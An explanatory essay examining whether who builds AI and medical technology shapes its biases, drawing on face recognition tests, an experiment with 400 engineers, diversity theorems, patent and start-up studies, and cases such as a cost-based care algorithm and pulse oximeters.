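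Face recognition software has improved greatly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system of March 2026 misses about 1 in 500 true matches between police portraits when set to produce one false match in a million. The rate of missed matches now varies little between groups, but the rate of false matches, where the software takes two people for one, varies a great deal. Averaged over the ten best systems in NIST's results of March 2025, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the NIST scientist who runs the tests, gives the example of a 2023 product that falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35.

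These ratios have some error because NIST uses country of birth in place of race, the photographs from different countries may come from different cameras, and a wrongly labelled visa photograph counts as a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation's researchers that in practice the gap between racial groups is closer to 1.5 times. Even so, nobody in the industry can now claim not to know about the gap, because NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists it by product name, beside each product's overall accuracy.

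Publishing the gaps has had mixed results, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause today. The Federation's researchers followed companies that had sent NIST several versions of their software. Some reduced the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years. Others did not, and for a few the ratio grew even as error rates fell for everyone. Companies with the same information behaved differently, so the rest of the explanation must be their data, their priorities or the difficulty of the problem.

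Comparing face recognition programs from different regions gives a rough test of the idea that builders overlook faults that do not affect them. The Federation cites a 2011 study in which Western programs did better on white faces and East Asian programs did better on East Asian faces, and Grother observes that some Chinese products still have low false match rates on Chinese faces. These results fit that idea, but companies in different regions have different photographs as well as different engineers, and the Federation thinks the photographs are the likely cause. NIST also lists a shortage of a group's faces in the training data as one possible source of false matches. A program could therefore do well on Chinese faces without its engineers having noticed anything about them.

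There is better evidence for step 2 in how people see faces. Psychologists have long known that most people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. Suppose a white engineer checks his system for mistakes by looking through pairs of photographs it has matched. He will spot a false match between two white men more easily than one between two Black women, and may accept the second pair as correct. This is the kind of gap in knowledge that step 2 describes, and caring about Black women would not remove it. But he would miss the fault only if he relied on his eyes, which he doesn't have to do in a test like NIST's, where the identities are on record.

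### An experiment with 400 engineers

None of this evidence varies the builders while keeping everything else the same. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues came closest in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They gave about 400 engineers the same job, let each work alone, and compared the 8.2 million predictions their programs produced.

Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a large American university and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were more experienced freelancers whom the researchers hired online. Nearly a third of those on the course had worked as software engineers for a well-known company. Of the whole group, 29 per cent were women, 52 per cent East Asian, 28 per cent white, 15 per cent Indian, and about 5 per cent Black or Latino.

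Each engineer had to write a program that predicts a person's score on a mathematics test from the kind of information found on a job application. The data came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people who were not in the training data and whose true scores the researchers knew. Some of these people appeared twice, with only their sex changed, so any difference between the two predictions came from the program.

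Chance decided which of four versions of the task an engineer received:

1. Training data with a realistic flaw in how people had come to be included, as when an employer has test scores only for the applicants it hired.
2. Data without that flaw.
3. The flawed data, with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The flawed data, the reminder, and a short jargon-free paper on how to correct for such flaws.

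The researchers also varied, again at random, how much the engineers stood to gain from accurate predictions.

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with sound data wrote less biased programs, and about a third of this benefit arose because they worked harder. They put in more hours and responded more to the rewards, presumably because effort improves a program more when the data is good. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than by removing bias. The technical paper helped those who understood and used it, but most recipients did not follow its advice, and as a group they wrote worse programs than engineers who received only the reminder.

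Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs than other engineers. They also found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased programs if they scored low on an implicit-bias test, which measures how quickly people link men with careers and women with family.

This result is disappointing for anyone who expects women to catch bias against women that their male colleagues miss. About 116 of the engineers were women, enough to detect a large difference but perhaps not a small one. About 20 were Black or Latino, or roughly five in each version of the task, which is too few to learn much about Black engineers.

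The task also gave participants little chance to draw on personal experience. Buolamwini learned that the robot could not detect her when she sat in front of it. Women in this experiment worked with a table of other people's ages, jobs and schooling, and the programs they wrote never judged them. The experiment tests whether women and minority engineers are more alert to bias in general, and it is good evidence that women, at least, are not. It does not test whether people notice a fault when they are the users it affects. Engineers have no chance to notice faults this way in many AI products, such as a parole algorithm that will never score them, but they will use others, such as a speech recogniser, themselves.

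### Why different errors help

Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage of mixed teams. Programs written by engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same mistakes about the same candidates, and this pattern was strongest for sex. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore gave better results than averaging two men's.

The arithmetic is simple. Take two predictors whose errors have the same variance V, which measures how widely the errors scatter, and a correlation r, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The variance of the average of their predictions is

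(V + V + 2rV) ÷ 4 = V(1 + r) ÷ 2.

Suppose V is 100, so that a typical error is 10 points on the mathematics test. This figure and the correlations below are invented. If two men's errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error of their average prediction has a variance of 90, and a typical error is 9.5 points. If a man's and a woman's errors have a correlation of 0.4, the variance is 70 and a typical error is 8.4 points. The woman predicts no better than the men, but the mixed pair does better because her errors are less correlated with the man's.

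Adding more people who make similar errors hardly improves a group's average prediction. If each person's errors have a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.8 with everyone else's, the average of ten predictions has an error variance of 82, and adding more people never brings it below 80. Ten men with such similar errors would therefore do worse than one man and one woman whose errors are much less correlated.

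Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the programs share. If both programs in the mixed pair rate women 5 points too low, so does their average. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, falls from 125 for one program to 95 for the pair, but 25 of that still comes from underrating women. Averaging would reduce that part only if the woman's program underrated women less than the man's, and the researchers looked for such a difference and didn't find one.

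The claim that builders overlook faults that do not affect them combines the idea that men and women overlook different things with the idea that women overlook fewer of the things that harm women. The experiment supports only the first. A company that adopted that idea would expect a mixed team to make better products for everybody, with no particular gain for the group that had been missing.

Real teams also rarely average their members' programs the way the researchers did afterwards by computer. In most companies one person writes the model and others comment on it, so whether a mistake gets corrected depends on whose view prevails when they disagree.

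### The theorem about diverse groups

People who want a general proof that diverse teams do better often cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, every solution to a problem has a value, and each problem solver has a fixed way of searching for better ones. Solvers take turns, each searching until they can find no improvement. Hong and Page assume that nobody finds the best solution from every starting point, but that wherever one solver gets stuck short of it, somebody else in the population can make progress. They prove that, if the pool of candidates is large enough, a randomly chosen team will almost certainly beat a team of the best individual solvers.

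Their simulation places 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step lengths, each between 1 and 12, and moves forward by any of them that leads to a higher value. A solver with steps of 2, 5 and 11 gets stuck in different places from one with steps of 3, 4 and 12. Teams of the ten best individual solvers reached an average of about 92.6, while teams of ten randomly chosen solvers reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

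The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial without its notation, because its assumptions already contain its conclusion. As the pool grows, the team of the best becomes copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random team comes to include, for each sticking point, someone who can get past it, and the assumptions guarantee that such people exist. She also thought that the gains in the simulation came from randomness rather than diversity.

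She seems to have been wrong on that last point. Daniel Singer reran the model for *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and found that the variety of steps does account for the gain. But Patrick Grim and colleagues showed in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends on the problem. When neighbouring solutions have similar values, as they usually do in engineering, a team of the best problem-solvers can do better than a diverse one.

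A more basic problem is that the model defines diversity as a difference in step lengths, not in sex or race. Applying it to AI companies requires evidence that men and women, or Black and white engineers, search for solutions differently. Without such evidence, the theorem gives no reason to hire for diversity of sex or race. The correlated errors that Cowgill and colleagues found are evidence that men and women differ in this way.

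### How diverse teams perform

Lukas Wallrich and colleagues pooled 615 reports on real teams for *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024), a meta-analysis whose methods a journal approved before the researchers saw the results. Diversity in demographic traits, in job-related traits such as training, and in ways of thinking was each associated with slightly better performance. The average correlation for each was below 0.1, which the researchers call insubstantial.

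If the correlation were exactly 0.1, a team with above-average diversity would have only about a 53 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation. The link was somewhat stronger for complex or creative tasks, which include much AI work, but it was seldom large.

An average effect this small is poor support for both the business case that companies like to make for diversity and the fear that diverse teams work badly. Most of the studies compare existing teams, so a well-run company might have teams that are both more diverse and better, without one causing the other. The studies' main limitation here is that they typically measure performance by a manager's rating, sales, or whether a project was finished. The symptom checker's team could score highly on all of these while its product misses heart attacks in women. Diversity could therefore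 have a tiny average effect on measured performance and still have a large effect, or none, on whether anyone notices such faults.

### What engineers report

The people who build AI systems mostly believe that diversity helps them find faults. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 members of four AI teams at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. The teams worked on a sign-language translator, prediction models for an oil and gas company, a language model for education, and face software for a cosmetics firm. From the interviews, the paper identifies six roles that diversity plays, including bringing more perspectives to the search for bias, encouraging empathy with users, and acting as a safeguard throughout development.

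One participant almost exactly described the I-methodology, saying that anyone who develops a product for himself "of course" thinks about his own experience. Another thought that a hypothetical all-white team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias. Of the 25 participants, 20 were white and one was Black, so when they say what a Black colleague would notice, they are mostly stating a theory they share with West and colleagues rather than reporting something they have seen.

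Other answers are stronger evidence because they describe events. Several participants talked about deaf people who had worked on a project. One recalled that having a deaf person there "completely changed the way we worked", and another said a deaf colleague had led the team to rethink its basic assumptions about how users would interact with the product. A participant also described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo (a condition that causes pale patches on the skin), whom standard models had failed to represent.

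de Souza Santos and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of the method. The interviewers knew who the participants were, the subject was fairness, and nobody reported any friction within diverse teams, although other research often finds it. People may have given the answers that they thought a decent colleague would give. The researchers measured no product, so they can't show that the sign-language translator made fewer errors because of its deaf team member. Nor is their account of the interviews entirely consistent. They give 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings, but even 22 interviews at the shortest length they mention, 23 minutes, would last over eight hours.

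Still, the story of the deaf colleague is what one would expect from Akrich and Harding, and it covers what the experiment with 400 engineers left out. Hearing engineers who build a sign-language translator know they can't use themselves as the model user. The deaf colleague tries the translator and sees what is wrong. The same should hold for a woman with a speech recogniser or a Black man with a camera, though less dramatically, because their colleagues may not realise there is anything to ask.

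One of the engineers said that without deaf people on the project, the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem. This is probably right. A team can gain the knowledge it lacks by testing its product on people unlike its members, but it will do so only if it suspects that something is missing.

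## Whether builders choose problems that people like them have

Cowgill and colleagues gave the 400 engineers in their experiment a problem to solve, whereas people in a company must also choose the problem. The executives behind the symptom checker chose to build an assistant for patients in general rather than an aid for people with sickle-cell disease, and careful coding would not change that choice. Step 2 of the argument also covers such choices. Men and women may choose to write different programs even if, as the experiment suggests, the programs they write are equally fair.

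Medicine is a good place to look for such differences, because it is often obvious whom a treatment is for.

### Patents for women's health

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, compared American biomedical patents by the sex of their inventors. They used National Library of Medicine software to classify the opening text of 441,504 patents from 1976 to 2010 as focused on women, men or neither (Koning, *Too few women get to invent*, The Conversation). Patents by women were 35 per cent more likely than patents by men to benefit women's health. Koning estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions for women over the period, an increase of 12 per cent.

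It may seem odd that a 35 per cent difference yields only 12 per cent more inventions. The World Economic Forum's *A lack of female scientists means fewer medical treatments for women* (2022) counts 373,774 patents from men's teams and 56,286 from women's, so women's teams produced 13 per cent of the total. If men's teams work on women's health at some rate p, women's teams do so at 1.35p, and the overall rate is

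(0.87 × p) + (0.13 × 1.35p) = 1.05p.

If there were as many women's teams as men's, the share of patents for women's health would be 1.175p, which is 12 per cent higher. The same figures imply that men's teams produced about five-sixths of the patents for women's health, because there were so many of them. The estimate assumes that the additional women would choose their subjects as the existing ones did, and that men would carry on as before.

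Men's teams produced more inventions for men than for women in 34 of the 35 years. Yet IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021) reports that women were more likely than men to focus on men's health as well as women's.

*Female Inventors and Inventions*, an earlier working paper by Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019), tests whether women produce more patents for women only because more of them go into gynaecology. It uses somewhat different measures and compares patents from the same year and technical class, by teams of the same size. Patents with at least one female inventor were 19 per cent more likely to concern women and 3 per cent more likely to concern men. The researchers then compared patents within increasingly narrow groups of diseases, ending with 1,571 categories that separate even atrial fibrillation from atrial flutter, two heart rhythm disorders. At most a third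 of the effect disappeared, so most of it must come from what women do within a field, such as asking how a treatment for diabetes should differ in pregnancy.

None of these controls deals with the employer. A company that makes breast-cancer drugs may attract women scientists, and its men will work on breast cancer too. But the employer's line of business is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because then the order of the inventors' names on a patent shouldn't matter much. A patent was 27 per cent more likely to concern women when a woman was the first-named inventor, whom the researchers treat as the leader, and 14 per cent more likely when women appeared only further down the list. In a follow-up, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020) found that 10 percentage points more female inventors in a research area brought 1.2 points more patents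 for women, but only when women led the teams.

Market demand is harder to rule out as an explanation. Demand for treating some disease in women might have risen and drawn in both female scientists and research on women. Koning and colleagues used surgical patents to gauge demand, because few women had started inventing in surgery. If demand explained the pattern in drugs, adjusting for surgical patents aimed at women should have weakened it, but it hardly did. They don't claim to have proved causation, since surgical patents can't reflect every change in demand, and they had no sudden change in the supply of female inventors to study.

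### Race and research topics

The patent studies leave out race. The best evidence on Black scientists comes from applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) sorted 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 into 150 topics by their wording. Just eight topics, with typical words such as "disparity", "socioeconomic" and "adolescent", accounted for 37.5 per cent of Black scientists' applications. Half of Black scientists' applications involved human subjects, compared with a third of white scientists'.

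This fits step 2, but a third of the Black applicants worked at the universities that get the least NIH money, compared with 22 per cent of the white applicants. A scientist without an expensive laboratory may study communities because that is the research she can afford.

*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) found similar patterns among 1.6 million first authors of American papers. Within health research, Black authors wrote disproportionately about racial disparities and sexually transmitted diseases, and women about pregnancy and nursing. The researchers estimate that if authors had matched the American population over the previous forty years, there would have been 29 per cent more articles on public health and 25 per cent more on gynaecology. They call this estimate coarse. They inferred race from surnames, counting each author as partly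 Black and partly white in proportion to how many Americans of each race have the name. This blurs the groups, so the real differences in topic are probably larger.

The link between people's backgrounds and the problems they choose does not hold everywhere. *Demographic Diversity and Economic Research* examines economists' doctoral dissertations and finds only limited evidence that, after allowing for other differences, researchers from underrepresented minorities are more likely to write about race. Doctoral students in economics learn a common set of methods and a fairly firm idea of what makes a good topic, which may leave less room for personal priorities.

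### Founders and their customers

*Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023) studied products that people used, whereas a patent may never become a product. It matched 3,380 phone apps from 1,679 venture-backed start-ups to the phones of a representative panel of Americans between 2017 and 2019. Women's share of the time spent on an app was 9 percentage points higher when all the founders were women than when all were men. Among apps of the same type, such as games or photography, the gap was 8 points. The gap came mainly from apps whose users were almost all women or almost all men.

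The pattern extended beyond phones and beyond founders' sex. In groceries and household goods, start-ups founded by women made a larger share of their sales to households headed by women, even within product groups as narrow as light beer. Older founders sold to older customers. People from rich families were more likely to start a company in finance than in food. Prices did not explain the result for household goods.

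A founder is her own boss, so an employer's choices don't complicate the comparison, and comparing apps within categories removes much of the effect of field. But a higher share for women could mean that more women use an app or that fewer men do. Einiö and colleagues estimated that women spent more time on apps with female founders, but the estimate was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. These figures are better evidence that founders attract people like themselves than that women's needs had been going unmet.

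### The market objection

An economist might say that who works at an AI company should have little effect on which problems it chooses, because women and Black people have money, and a company that ignores them loses those customers to a rival. A male executive can see from a sales forecast that there is demand for a product for endometriosis. If he neglects the forecast because the subject bores him, he earns less than a competitor who doesn't, and investors will back the competitor. Market research is cheap compared with training a large model. A chatbot also costs little to offer to one more person, so its maker gains from every group it can win over. On this view, companies will build what people will pay for, and competition limits how far founders can follow their own interests.

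The studies that seem to contradict this view also partly support it. Only 14 per cent of the app start-ups had any female founder, yet women accounted for 54 per cent of the time spent on the average app. Even for apps founded entirely by men, the figure must have been about 53 per cent. Men also produced most of the patents for women's health. In three of the five years from 2006 to 2010, the United States granted more patents focused on women than on men, although women's teams made up about a sixth of the total. Einiö and colleagues note that the link between inventors' sex and patents for women has weakened in the life sciences, perhaps because public funders promoted research on women's health, which suggests that funding can change what men work on.

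The objection is weaker for small groups. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 5 million of them women and 1.2 million of them Black, and a new feature costs $3 million to build and earns $1 from each person who wants it. A feature that every woman wants makes a profit of $2 million, while one that every Black user wants loses $1.8 million. A company that cares only about profit will build only the first. Here the market explains the neglect, and hiring would change nothing unless the new staff persuaded the company to accept a loss. The same is true when the customer is not the user, as with the clinics that buy the symptom checker.

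Even for large groups, the objection depends on companies knowing what people would pay for. Madam C. J. Walker became a millionaire by selling hair products to Black women, after years of trouble with her own scalp. Her fortune shows that these customers had money to spend, and suggests that established companies had left much of their demand unmet.

### Why companies might miss a market

One reply to the objection is that founders lack information, because they mostly know people like themselves. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025), in *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality*, tested this with Finnish students whose classmates happened to include different shares of women and of people from poor families. Students with more female classmates later did more business aimed at women. Among students who founded a company, those with more classmates from poor families were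 more likely to sell necessities. The students' own sex and background did not change, so the difference must come from whom they had met. The effects were largest for men and for people from rich families.

This is good evidence that experience changes what founders work on, and that men can acquire some of that experience. It is weaker evidence that companies overlook profitable markets, because the founders who had studied with poorer classmates earned no more than they otherwise would have. If serving poorer customers had been a neglected and unusually profitable business, those founders should have earned more. Several markets seem instead to have been about equally profitable, so founders could follow their interests without earning less.

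A second reply is that companies do test the market, but on the wrong people. In *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments*, Cao, Koning and Nanda (2021) studied 5,742 start-ups that launched products between 2016 and 2018 on Product Hunt, a website where users try new technology and vote for what they like. Nine in ten of its users were men. The researchers scored each product by whether the words in its description were closer in meaning to "she" or to "he". Period-proof underwear was closer to "she", and a catcher for beard clippings was closer to "he".

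Before launch, the quarter of products aimed most clearly at women were growing as fast as the rest. In the year after launch, they had about 45 per cent less web traffic than gender-neutral products. The most masculine products did as well as gender-neutral ones, so a narrow target market does not explain the gap. Prejudice against female founders does not fully explain it either, because the gap was just as large when every founder was a man.

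Product Hunt's daily email made it possible to test whether the shortage of women on the site caused the growth gap. The email goes out hours after most of the day's products have launched and is mainly about older products. When it featured something aimed at women, more women visited the site that day and voted for the new products aimed at women, while men's votes did not change. Founders couldn't know in advance what the email would contain, so whether they launched on such a day was close to random. On the days when the email appealed most to women, the growth gap disappeared.

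A founder with few women among her testers cannot solve the problem by discounting the men's opinions, because the remaining sample is too small. Suppose 30 per cent of women would keep using her product and 100 people try it, 10 of them women. There is a 15 per cent chance that at most one of the 10 would keep using it, and she may well give up. If 50 of the testers are women, the chance that at most five of them would keep using it is less than one in a thousand. Start-ups with more experience of the site fared no better than newcomers.

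Product Hunt's users are themselves product managers, engineers and investors, so the industry is its own first customer. A mostly male workforce can therefore hold back products for women even if no builder prefers to serve men. This supports the argument that readers usually take from West and colleagues, though for a different reason from the one in step 2. It also suggests that finding more women to test products would be a cheaper remedy than hiring. Cao and colleagues can't explain why so few sites with mostly female users have appeared to do this, given the apparent demand.

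The third reply is that investors, most of whom are men, choose which products get funded. Women's share of the time spent on an app was 16 percentage points higher when all the venture capitalists behind it were women, a larger gap than the one for founders' gender. But only 6 per cent of the app start-ups had a female investor, and founders of products for women may approach female investors first. Cao and colleagues found that start-ups with products aimed at women were less likely to raise money in the years after a launch to mostly male testers. Only about 200 of the start-ups they studied raised any money, so that estimate is uncertain. Neither result shows that male investors turned down companies that would have made money.

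Public funders also influence which problems get studied, so scientists may not get to work on the ones they prioritise. In Hoppe and colleagues' data, the topic with the lowest success rate of all 150 had "ovary", "fertility" and "reproductive" as its typical words. NIH funded 7.5 per cent of those applications, compared with 28.7 per cent for research on smell. Six of the eight topics that Black scientists most favoured also had below-average success rates, and topic choice accounted for more than a fifth of the funding gap between Black and white applicants.

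### How far this applies to AI

These studies cover patents, grants, apps and start-up websites, mostly from before 2020, and were not designed to study AI. They probably apply best to small companies that build a specialised product on top of someone else's model, as the makers of the symptom checker might. In these companies, as with phone apps, a few founders choose the problem, and people in the technology industry are likely to be the first to try the product.

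These findings apply less well to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. A general chatbot is for everybody, whereas the gap between male and female founders came mainly from apps that were nearly all for one sex. Large teams also share decisions, and in medicine, having women in supporting roles made no difference to the share of patents aimed at women. Few of the executives in AI roles at AI companies are women. In a general product, any bias toward one sex would be more likely to appear in smaller choices, such as whether the medical test questions include menopause.

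Whether builders choose problems that people like them have also depends on the field. Koning and colleagues limit their argument to medicine, where physical differences between the sexes matter more. Men and women have much the same needs from software that finds bugs in code. The patent results are a better guide to medical AI. If women led 14 per cent of medical AI companies and favoured women's health as strongly as female inventors do, raising their share to half would increase the number of products for women by about 12 per cent.

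None of the studies of inventors and founders gives a comparable figure for Black people. Research on scientists suggests that Black researchers favour problems that affect Black communities, at least in health. But AI companies recruit mainly from computing and mathematics, where training is more like that in economics than in public health, and the tendency was weak among economists.

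## Medical systems that worked less well for Black patients and women

Medicine has the best-documented cases of products that companies made for every patient but that worked less well for Black patients or for women. Writers often cite these cases as evidence that it matters who builds AI. The faults were real, and some were large. But almost nobody has recorded who was on the teams, so any link between a fault and the makeup of a team has to be inferred from how the fault arose.

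### A score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with several serious illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks the candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

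The software took each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. From these it predicted the cost of the patient's care in the following year, as a proxy for need. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for any patient above the 55th percentile.

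Suppose two women, Carol and Denise, have diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease, and are equally ill. Carol, who is white, sees two specialists and has a minor operation, and her care costs $9,000 a year. Denise, who is Black, lives two bus rides from the clinic, can't easily leave work, and stopped trusting the hospital after staff ignored her mother's pain. Her care costs $7,200. Software trained on many such records will predict about $9,000 for Carol and $7,200 for Denise, and both predictions will be right. If a programme assigns a nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, Carol will get one, but Denise won't qualify until she is sicker than Carol.

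Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

This fault appears only when somebody compares the scores with patients' illness, so the obvious precautions would have missed it. The software already ignored race, and splitting its errors by race would have shown almost nothing, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

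Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those whom the score selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill, and the Black share rose to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during that year, whereas real software has to predict them. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three versions on the hospital's own data that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict.

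| Label that the software predicted | Black share of the top 3 per cent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the chosen group, and that group accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. Even the last version may undercount Denise's needs, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor also has fewer diagnoses on record.

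The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried training the system to predict a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

The doctors who had the final say corrected little of the fault. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

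Obermeyer and colleagues had no information on who built the software. They found that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also used cost as the label, and that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Because so many organisations made the same choice, it seems to reflect a habit of the profession more than one team's oversight, though their teams may have had similar members and training.

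*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would distort a label based on cost, and that ethics staff and clinicians may not have known enough to notice. The manufacturer's quick confirmation of the fault is better evidence than this after-the-fact explanation, because it shows that the company already had the data to find it.

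Some scholars do blame the makeup of the field. In a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, the computer scientist Matt Kusner and the statistician Joshua Loftus write that the shortage of women and minorities "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". Their example is face detection that fails on Black faces, probably because developers trained it largely on white people. But they attribute the unfairness of the health-care algorithm discussed at the start of the article to its use of cost.

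### Pulse oximeters on darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light, so the balance of red and infrared light that gets through indicates the oxygen level. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light too, and more of the red than the infrared. The device converts the balance into a percentage using a curve that its maker worked out from volunteers, and the curve can be wrong for people whose skin differs from the volunteers'. An oximeter is not AI, but hospitals feed its readings into AI software.

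*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed an acceptable oxygen saturation of 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. A doctor who relied on the device would have missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

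Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues note that the first reports that pulse oximeters had trouble on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Hewlett-Packard had already tested an ear oximeter on Black volunteers in the 1970s, according to the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas's *How a Popular Medical Device Encodes Racial Bias* (2020). The device used eight wavelengths of light instead of two. Cheaper finger clips later took over the market.

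American testing rules let the fault continue. The 2013 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggested testing an oximeter on ten or more healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15 per cent if that was more, should have dark skin. A finger clip passed if its typical error across all of them was no more than 3 percentage points. Suppose the typical error is 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 4 points for two dark-skinned ones. The guidance combines errors by averaging their squares and taking the square root:

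√((8 × 2² + 2 × 4²) ÷ 10) = √6.4 ≈ 2.5.

The device passes easily, with an error twice as large on dark skin.

The FDA first warned about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. Its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), released in January 2025, proposed stricter tests. Manufacturers would test more people and classify their skin with the Monk scale, a set of ten shades, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. Makers of oximeters already on sale could submit new data, which the agency intends to review within 30 days, and it would publish a list of the devices it had reviewed, Undark (2025) reports.

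The draft is not final or binding, and the 2013 guidance that FDA officials want it to replace remains in place. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency put the final version among its second-tier priorities for the coming year, behind its guidance on AI devices and surgical robots. The agency publishes documents in that tier if it has the resources.

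Manufacturers have started to compete on accuracy across skin tones anyway. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Philips won clearance for a clip with a typical error of 1.6 points across a range of skin tones. Medtronic has clearance for a processor that it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and a single error figure for all volunteers can hide a gap between skin tones, as in the example above.

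In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly weakens or stops at night, and doctors often count an episode only if a pulse oximeter shows a fall in oxygen. A team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that this method picked up roughly 20 per cent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones (Healthcare in Europe, *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). Doctors usually call apnoea moderate from 15 events an hour. If a white patient has 17 by this count, a Black patient whose breathing falters just as often would have about 14 and be diagnosed with mild apnoea.

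### Photographs of skin and X-rays of the chest

Software that looks for skin cancer in photographs is trained on collections with few pictures of dark skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested three such programs on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. All three did worse on dark skin. Given one malignant and one benign growth, one program would pick out the malignant one 61 per cent of the time on the lightest skin and 50 per cent on the darkest, no better than chance.

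Further training on the varied photographs closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. This is good evidence that the original training photographs caused the gap. The labels may have contributed too, because dermatologists often label training photographs by eye, and the dermatologists in this study also did worse on dark skin.

Later work shows that a program can work about equally well on all skin tones and still widen the gap in doctors' accuracy. In *Deep Learning-Aided Decision Support for Diagnosis of Skin Disease Across Skin Tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 general doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from such a program made both groups much more accurate, but the general doctors gained more on light skin, and their gap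 widened by about 5 points.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs*, trained standard classifiers on large public collections of American X-rays and counted how often the software marked a sick patient as healthy, which could make the patient wait longer for a radiologist. This error was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

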